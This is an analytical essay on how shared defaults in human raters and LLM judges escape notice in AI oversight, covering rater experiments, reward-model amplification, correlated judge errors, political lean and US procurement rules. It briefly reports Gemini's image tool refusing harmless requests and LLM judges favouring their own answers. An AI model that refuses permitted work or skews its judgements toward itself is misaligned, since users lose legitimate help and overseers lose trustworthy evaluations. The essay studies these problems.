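Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, mainly when all the unhappy faces were black. They seem to have reacted to an unflattering picture of their own group, which is closer to the hostile media effect than to a general ability to see what others take for granted. If they simply had a different default, as in the matching account, they should also have objected more to a training set with no black faces, and there is little sign that they did. The result is discouraging for developers who hope that a more diverse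 group of raters will catch unmarked defaults, because most such defaults don't insult anyone.

Some participants may have noticed the racial pattern in the training photographs without reporting it, because they were asked to judge whether the AI was fair. The photographs are evidence of that only to someone who knows how training works. A person could notice that the sad faces were black and assume that the software would handle it. When participants saw the AI make more mistakes on black faces than on white ones, they did call it biased, and then paid little attention to the training data. Asking "Were the sad faces mostly black or mostly white?" would have shown whether participants missed the pattern or saw it without realizing why it mattered.

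### Comparing the three accounts

| Account | What it predicts | European professionals | Résumé screening | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | People pass over a lean they share and resist the opposite one | Mostly against: advice moved people about equally, whatever they preferred | Against: participants followed both directions equally | Mixed: black participants saw more bias, but mainly when black faces were unhappy |
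| Deference | People accept a lean in either direction, especially from a machine | Weak support: fair and biased advice had the same small influence | Strong support on direction, but no human adviser for comparison | Not tested |
| Aggregation | People miss a lean in single cases and report it when they see many together | Not tested: the researchers disclosed the lean | Not tested: each person saw one severely biased list | Against: most people reported no bias in a whole set |

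Deference best explains the results when studies measure what people choose, though it is better described as going along with advice than as trusting machines. How strongly people defer seems to depend on whether they have their own reasons for deciding. Matching better explains the results of the experiments with opinionated autocomplete and flattering chatbots, which asked people what bias they saw.

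These results are compatible if noticing a bias and resisting it are largely separate. People's own views would then affect whether they complain about an AI, while the effort and drawbacks of disagreeing would affect whether they follow it. The evidence for this is mixed. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, recognising a chatbot's bias made no clear difference to how much it influenced people, but in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, people who noticed the bias relied on the recommendations less. If the two are largely separate, that would explain why telling the European professionals about the bias achieved so little, since it only helped them notice it.

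### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without question.

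The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had most of the understanding and authority that Article 14 describes. They knew how the AI worked and that it discriminated, they could see how it had graded each characteristic, and they were free to ignore it. Even so, the generic AI made their decisions less favourable to women and Italians. An employer could therefore give its reviewers this understanding and authority and still get discriminatory results.

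The warning about automation bias also fits these results poorly, because the professionals rejected the AI's strongest advice nearly half the time. If they had relied on it even less, the generic AI would have skewed their decisions less, but the fair AI would also have done less to reduce the effect of their own preference for women. Whether a reviewer should trust an AI more or less depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is more biased, and a reviewer can't tell that from one applicant.

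Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking the final decisions that people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias that reviewers add. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that reviewers need clear rules on when to override, which the professionals had asked for in their interviews. Such rules would help with faults that are visible in a single case, but someone has to look at the totals across cases to find a skew.

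Article 10 of the Act requires developers to examine their training data for bias. The experiments with photographs suggest that looking through the data is a poor way to do this, at least for untrained people. Counting the faces by race and emotion would have revealed the problem immediately, but only if someone had thought to count by race.

AI can also influence reviewers before they see any recommendation. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports how 22 American recruiters described their use of generative AI in late 2025. They generally believed that they had the final say, but AI tools were also helping to define job qualifications, write interview scoring criteria and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who rejects an AI's preferred candidate may still be judging everyone by standards that the AI drafted, and there is no recommendation to override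 when those standards are being written.

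## What happens when the judges share the model's defaults?

Developers usually collect ratings of an answer from many people, or from several LLM judges, so that their individual quirks cancel out. This works for quirks that vary from judge to judge, but not for a default that most of the judges share.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a rater scores each answer as

score = *q* + *b* × *d* + *e*

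Here *q* is the answer's quality, and *d* is 1 if the answer takes the default form, such as a male surgeon, and 0 if it doesn't. *b* is the bonus the rater gives the default form, and *e* is noise, such as a lapse of attention, that is independent across raters. Averaging a hundred raters' scores cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves a shared bonus unchanged. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and every rater's bonus is 0.5, the bonus is half the size of the noise in one rater's score and five times its size in the average. Adding raters therefore makes a shared default easier for a reward model to learn.

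Most preference data consists of choices between two answers instead of scores. Under the usual formula for such choices, known as Bradley–Terry, the chance that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 is

*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores without the noise. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters have a bonus of +0.5, and 10 per cent have a bonus of −0.5 because they slightly favour the less usual form. Given two equally good answers, only one of which takes the default form, the first group picks the default 62 per cent of the time and the second group 38 per cent. Overall the default wins 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 60 per cent. Majority votes enlarge this advantage. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, the default wins 65 per cent of the time, and with 101 raters it wins 98 per cent.

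With an even split between the two groups, the default wins 50 per cent of these pairs and the reward model learns no bonus, even though each rater is as biased as before. The bias can be detected from the raters' disagreement, but only by looking at each rater's record. On a single pair, two randomly chosen raters agree 50 per cent of the time with an even split and 52 per cent with the 90–10 split, a difference nobody would notice. After about 130 such pairs per rater, most raters' leanings could be distinguished from chance.

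A larger bonus makes the problem harder to spot. When neither answer is better and every rater has a bonus of 2, the default wins 88 per cent of the time and two raters agree 79 per cent of the time. A manager who uses agreement to check data quality would probably take that as a good sign. If half the raters had a bonus of −2 instead, agreement would fall to 50 per cent and the skew would disappear. High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, but that could be quality or a shared default, so it isn't evidence that there is no skew.

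### Do raters prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a bonus of this kind in real preference data. They expected raters to favour familiar, easy-to-read text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability that a base model assigns to its wording. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained on people's preferences.

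The study compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When an answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were multiplied by 1.42 to 1.47, equivalent to a win rate of about 59 per cent. That happens to be close to the 60 per cent in the invented example.

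Across four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the choices and picked the more typical answer about 58 to 60 per cent of the time. In another, people compared summaries and chose the more typical one 52 to 56 per cent of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues did not match these pairs for correctness, so some typical answers may have been preferred because they were better. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers could differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

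Zhang and colleagues also worked out what such a bonus does in training. Developers typically reward a model for high predicted scores and penalise it for moving away from the base model. If *α* is the weight that raters give to typicality and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best strategy is to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model)^*γ* × exp(*q* / *β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α* / *β*

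Among equally good answers, only the first part matters. Any positive *α* makes *γ* greater than 1, so common answers become more common. For example, if the base model makes 60 per cent of surgeons men, a *γ* of 2 raises the figure to 69 per cent and a *γ* of 5 raises it to 88 per cent. The HelpSteer estimate of *α*, about 0.6, can't be used directly in this formula, because it refers to the average probability per word or word fragment and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

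Uniform answers may also have causes other than raters' taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text they are meant to imitate. It also cites work in which the largest drop in variety came while some models were learning from example answers, and while others were being trained on preferences. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes uniform answers to a failure to choose at random. When all the options should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. A model with this fault could write nearly all its surgeons as men even if raters had no preference.

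Some of the variety survives training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked this way to name a US state, gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. But web text has its own defaults, so recovering the base model's variety does not remove skew that the base model already had.

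### Why ChatGPT delved

Users noticed early on that ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". If raters liked those words, the habit would be a visible example of training amplifying a small shared preference. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have tested this twice.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports a study in which 201 people in India were recruited to choose between two versions of a scientific abstract, one of which contained several overused words. Overall, the 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference. When the version with overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58 per cent of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with overused words about 52 per cent of the time, a difference too small for the study to confirm.

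The second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), began by comparing two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, a base model and one that had gone through preference training. Both versions completed 9,853 half-finished abstracts. The trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 4 and 0.6 for the base model. Of the 814 words it used significantly more often than the base model did, it also used 813 more often than the human authors did. The two versions differ in other ways, including training on example answers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that raters caused the overuse.

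Juzek and Ward then generated 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had the same topic and similar length, but one used many of these words and the other used few. They left out the most notorious words, including "delve". They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of the 4,039 usable ratings.

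Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The results of their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The two studies suggest a similar small preference, but neither establishes it.

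The results for "nuanced" are harder to explain. It had the largest increase of any word in the trained Llama, yet participants chose the wordier version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent when it didn't. Perhaps earlier raters liked the word and readers came to dislike it after seeing it too often. "Delve" may have changed in the same way, from sounding learned to sounding machine-written. Readers can evidently penalise a default once it becomes marked, but by then the default may have been through years of training.

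Typicality bias can't explain these words either, because the base model hardly used them. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Whatever the reason, raters can have a common taste that users don't share. Most published complaints about "delve" came from the Global North, and measuring agreement among raters would not have predicted them.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

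LLM judges are not necessarily more independent than the human raters they replace. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of how similar two models are. It uses multiple-choice questions and adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree simply because both are right.

For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions, *c*obs, is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance is

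*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × *m*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). The similarity score is then

*κ* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of five-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.65. If they give the same answer to 86 per cent of the questions, *κ* is 0.21 / 0.35, or 0.6. A score of zero would mean they agree no more often than independent models would.

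Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, first as multiple choice and then for a free-text answer. Nine LLM judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

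Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. The remaining correlation could arise without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will approve a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, much as human raters do in the matching account.

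Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of it. The models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones also share many errors.

Several studies from 2026 express the overlap as the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

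effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

As the number of judges *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 / *r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar overlap among judges that checked product descriptions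 for online shops.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
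| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the overlap in the strongest models' errors, because adjusting for it barely changed the overlap on the main test. Combining leading models from different companies didn't help much either, since their errors correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, which is an argument for panels that mix the two.

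All these studies measure errors against a right answer. In Kohli's study, the right answer is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so a default the annotators shared would count as correct. But there is no right answer to whether the next fictional surgeon should be a man. Judges that share errors on factual questions may well share social defaults too, but none of these studies tested that.

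Automated searches for bias have the same limit. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a "teacher" model to rewrite the worse of two answers so that it appealed to a suspected bias, such as a preference for longer answers. When a judge wrongly chose the rewritten answer, the teacher used the judge's explanation to identify more biases to test. The search found 48 biases in a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in one with 14 billion. One was a preference for novelty, the opposite of typicality bias, so AI judges don't always favour the familiar. But the search can only confirm a bias on questions with a known answer, and a teacher that shares a judge's default is unlikely to suggest it as a bias.

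### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Many experiments have found that LLM judges prefer their own answers to other models'. This preference would preserve defaults particularly directly, because an assistant trained on its own verdicts would be rewarded for whatever it already does.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers comes from hard questions. Researchers usually measure this preference by counting how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. But a judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to recognise a good answer, and so may pick its own by chance. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the votes the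 judge's own answer received beyond those the substitute received.

They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control. On average it accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. Some bias remained, as in these results on open-ended requests:

| Judge | Chance of picking its own losing answer | Difference from another model's losing answer |
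|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

Larger Qwen judges picked their own losing answers less often, but a higher share of those picks came from real self-preference. Without the control, a developer would have concluded that the bias shrinks as models grow.

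The control addresses favouritism better than shared defaults. If a judge rates another model's poor answer as highly as its own, it may be guessing, or both answers may have a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. The control subtracts the effect in either case. A judge could therefore show no self-preference and still inflate the scores of every model that resembles it, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest.

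In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used an experiment that does not depend on hard questions. They asked models to match their own name or a rival's with words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90 per cent of its matches. Through the interface for programmers, where nothing told the model what it was, the figure was 51 per cent. Telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91 per cent, and telling it that it was Claude lowered the figure to less than 1 per cent.

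Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI products connected to those models. The preference followed the identity the researchers assigned, whether true or false, so the quality of the answers can't explain it. A developer may be able to avoid much of this bias by hiding who wrote an answer, but that wouldn't help with a default that shows in the text itself.

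### Judging the politics of news articles

AI judges also share some errors when they assess political slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles from late 2025. The models rated each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). Their ratings averaged 0.26 points further left than the reference labels, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. The paper describes this as a tendency to read neutral articles as left-leaning.

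| Reference label | Model ratings | Ratings that matched the label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 78 | 19.2% |
| Left | 1,425 | 42.4% |
| Lean left | 8,084 | 31.4% |
| Centre | 9,182 | 47.6% |
| Lean right | 4,546 | 19.9% |
| Right | 3,389 | 25.5% |
| Far right | 728 | 2.1% |

The models recognised far-left articles about nine times as often as far-right ones, but the far-left figure is based on only 78 ratings from 26 models, or about three articles. Fifteen of those ratings (19.2 per cent) were correct. The milder categories are better evidence, and the models did better on the left in those too. These findings are not entirely separate, since a general shift to the left in the models' ratings would by itself make right-leaning labels harder to match.

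The labels are also rough because they come from Ground News, which rates whole publications. Every article from a far-right outlet therefore counts as far right, even a plain report of a storm, and a model that reasonably called that report neutral would be marked wrong. This probably explains some of the poor scores at the extremes. It could also explain some of the overall shift if right-wing outlets publish more articles that seem neutral on their own.

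The models' own politics do not easily explain their errors. Most of the models gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, and a judge that treats left-wing views as normal should see left-leaning articles as neutral and neutral ones as leaning right. These models instead placed neutral articles too far left. Their own economic views also had almost no correlation with their errors on economic news (0.065), although 26 models with broadly similar politics are too few to rule out a moderate link. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that the models learned shared labelling habits, or that safety training made them cautious about calling anything extreme.

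A judge's political leaning may matter less when the task is to compare sources. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis with four alternative models that earlier research had placed at different points on the political spectrum. They matched human coders' labels about as well as the original model did, and each reproduced the main differences between left- and right-leaning stations. But the models disagreed about how partisan the coverage was and where it lay on the scale. Such disagreement matters much more for deciding whether an assistant's answer is neutral than for ranking stations. To judge neutrality, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose its AI judges partly for their political differences.

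## Against what standard should a default be judged?

A judge who says that an article or an answer leans left needs a neutral point to compare it with, and someone has to choose that point. The same is true of every other skew. People make the choice using both facts, such as how many nurses are women, and opinions about what the output should resemble.

### One nurse, five verdicts

Suppose a hundred people ask an assistant to "write a story about a nurse". Ninety of the nurses are women, and eighty of the stories take place in the United States. (The figures are invented.)

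| Reference | Ninety women in a hundred | Eighty stories set in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Current nursing workforce, worldwide | Roughly in line | Far too many, because most nurses work elsewhere |
| World population | 40 too many | About 76 too many |
| User's own country, if 60% of its nurses are women and it isn't the United States | 30 too many | 80 too many |
| Equal shares | 40 too many | 79 or 80 too many |
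| Equal treatment when the detail is swapped | A count can't tell | A count can't tell |

The actual workforce is the obvious standard for anyone who wants fiction to resemble life, but using it also reproduces the effects of whatever has kept men out of nursing. World population and equal shares give about the same result for sex, because about half of all people are women, but very different results for nationality. If stories matched world population, about four in a hundred would feature an American and seventeen or eighteen an Indian. If every country had an equal share, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as many stories as India. An auditor who wants equal shares must therefore decide how to divide people into groups.

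If defaults were judged against the user's own country, GPT-4o would be at fault for suggesting Christmas to Indian writers but not to Americans. To meet this standard, however, the assistant has to know where the user is. If it guesses from a name or a dialect, it is treating people differently based on the same cues that auditors use to test for discrimination.

To test for equal treatment, an auditor asks the assistant for some stories about a female nurse and others about a male nurse, then compares them. The assistant fails if the men tend to win promotion while the women comfort patients, even if it makes half of its nurses men when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Equal treatment doesn't require any particular share of women, so an assistant that makes 90% of its nurses women could pass.

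A text's purpose can narrow the choice of standard. A careers office that wants to show who works in nursing today should use workforce shares, but one that wants more men to apply has a reason not to. For an ordinary short story, collecting more data can't settle the choice.

### When a default is a good guess

Defaults save effort and are often right. If Haspelmath is correct that "unmarked" very often just means "frequent", people mostly leave out what their listeners would have guessed. An assistant that asked about every character's sex, race and nationality before starting a story would be tiresome to use.

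This defence works best when there is a fact to guess. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator who turns a message about a nurse into English often has to pick. Suppose 90 per cent of nurses are women. An assistant that always writes "she" will be right 90 per cent of the time. One that matches the workforce by writing "she" in a random 90 per cent of cases will be right only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The most accurate policy therefore refers to every nurse as "she", a skew of ten percentage points from the workforce figures that justified the guess.

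The two policies also differ in whom they get wrong. In a hundred messages, always writing "she" produces ten mistakes, all about men. Matching the workforce produces eighteen, nine about men and nine about women. The first policy makes fewer mistakes, but it gets every male nurse wrong, and someone who objects to that may prefer the second policy, or a translation that says "they".

A fictional nurse has no sex until the writer chooses one, so neither choice is more accurate. The usual choice can still be defended because readers take in a familiar character easily. That is an advantage in one story, but a weaker reason for making the same choice in millions of them.

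### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google had to withdraw a correction to a default of this kind. Earlier image generators tended to draw light-skinned people when the prompt said only "a person". Google tuned its Gemini app to show a wider range of people, and it began generating images of people at the start of the month. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures of black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of popes and American founding fathers who were not white men. Some also found that Gemini would draw a black couple but not a white one.

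Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February and began to restore the feature only in late August. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

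The speed of the reaction shows that people readily report output that departs sharply from what they expect. That fits the matching account, and so does the contrast with earlier image generators, whose skew towards light skin was found mostly by researchers and journalists who compared many pictures. But the contrast isn't a fair test, because a black soldier in the German army of 1943 is close to a plain historical error that anyone can spot in one picture, while a skew in pictures of nurses exists only across many.

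Public complaints also come from the most alert users, who may be nothing like a typical rater. If only one user in 100,000 would notice a fault and post about it, an app with five million users would still produce fifty posts. Many of the people who spread the pictures already distrusted the politics of technology companies, so they had a reason to look for faults. Google's own checks had evidently let the images through. Perhaps its testers mostly used prompts such as "a nurse", for which images of a range of people look fine, though that is a guess.

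The outcry also doesn't show which standard is right. We can check a picture of a German soldier in 1943 against the historical record. With a picture of a nurse, viewers' expectations are themselves the default in dispute, so a developer can't treat their surprise as proof that the picture is wrong.

### Is a political lean a fault?

People who agree that an assistant leans left may still disagree about whether the lean should be corrected. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to rank five moral principles used in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All seven put care first and fairness second. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist best known for this list, sent the reply that became the paper's title when they emailed him the results. On a dozen political scales,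 ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, while Gemini had no measurable lean.

Neuman and colleagues object to calling this "bias", a word they reserve for prejudiced or closed-minded judgement. They say two people who weigh the same principles differently have an epistemic difference, and that debate consists of such differences. They trace the lean to training text full of democratic, rights-focused argument. They compare the lean to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

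This argument is partly right. Conservatives also value care and fairness, so a model that relies on those two principles is using values both sides share. But conservatives more often emphasise the other three as well, and the two sides disagree about how much weight those three deserve. The comparison with Rawls is weaker, because a model learns from people who knew their place in society when they wrote.

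Neuman and colleagues' own findings also complicate the claim that the lean simply emerges from the text. Fine-tuning generally increased it, and they list among its causes raters' guidelines and safety training, both of which developers chose. Whether a lean comes from honest sources or a programmer's whim doesn't determine whether it is right or welcome.

The best defence of a lean is that it reflects the facts. If the evidence strongly favours the answer that one party prefers, an accurate assistant will seem to side with that party. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall argues that an assistant should say so when the evidence is overwhelming. An assistant can be wrong even when it avoids taking sides. In the same month as the trouble over its images, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it left the answer to each individual.

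Hall argues that on questions of competing values, by contrast, an assistant should lay out the main perspectives and the trade-offs between them, and that a lean is a fault wherever it came from. The argument for this standard is that a popular assistant gives its default to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never chose it and can't see how it arose, while a columnist with strong opinions is one voice among many. The autocomplete experiments suggest that such a default can also move opinions. An assistant could reach a conclusion about whether executions deter murder, because that is a matter of evidence. But I think Hall is right that it shouldn't settle for everyone, by default, the moral question of whether a murderer deserves to die.

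But almost nobody wants an assistant to be neutral about whether slavery is wrong, even though that is a value judgement. People who favour neutrality therefore have to say how contested a question must be before the rule applies. The 30 per cent cut-off in the LessWrong repeat of the *Washington Post*'s test is sensible, but it would give different results in Sweden, or in the United States fifty years ago.

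For this reason some people conclude there is no neutral point. Hall accepts that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, and recounts how American broadcasting struggled with the problem. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led stations to avoid controversy, because they might have to give time to anyone who asked for it. Neutrality can also give fringe views equal standing, or favour the status quo.

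Auditors can still tell better approximations from worse ones. Hall mentions the Ideological Turing Test, which a person passes by explaining a position so well that people who hold it would take the speaker for one of their own. An assistant could pass for one side and fail for the other, and auditors could see the difference without locating the political centre. The choice of reference point matters most for small leans, and a large lean may remain when the reference point changes. Neuman and colleagues measured each model against its own estimate of the typical American, and report that using the midpoints of the scales would have made almost no difference. In 2025, respondents from both American parties also saw a left lean in most models' answers.

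### What US federal rules require

The US government requires a version of neutrality in the language models it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's opening section criticises a model, evidently Gemini, for changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

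Because the rule includes the word "intentionally", it restricts attempts to correct a default more than the default itself. If an assistant picked up its default nurse from training text, no developer intended it, but Google did intend to make Gemini's pictures more varied. The Brennan Center (2025) objected that contracts would depend on each agency's own definition of truth and neutrality.

In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March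 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further. Under its contract clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour, which comes close to banning skew regardless of the developer's intent. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. If they don't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment. Read literally, though, the clause protects every viewpoint, including false ones, and it doesn't specify what happens when neutrality conflicts with truth-seeking.

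Neither document specifies what a lean should be measured against or how large it must be to count as a violation. The *Post*'s test and a repeat of it on LessWrong gave very different results for the same models, so whoever picks the test could largely decide the verdict.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, twice changed how much it would demand. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

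| Version | What contractors must do | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the two principles | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogma, with DEI as the example |
| Draft of June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | The same, without the example |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective | No ban on partisan judgements, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

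Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had criticised the June draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is a deviation from the agency's existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

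The softer wording doesn't replace the executive order. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates on 20 October and told them that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had separately ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

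All these rules apply to what the government buys. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, proposed something close to such regulation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the draft to 1 July 2026, with comments open until 31 July. The commission argues that companies may be deceiving customers if they steer answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. Rozen and Godoy's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) reports that this could include training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers.

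The draft, as quoted in TechFreedom's (2026) comments, calls truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives" of people's requests. The commission would therefore judge an assistant partly by what consumers expect of it. Gemini's images of German soldiers would probably have failed that standard. A default that most consumers share is much less likely to fail it, because an answer that agrees with their assumptions gives them no reason to feel deceived.

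## Which oversight designs make defaults visible?

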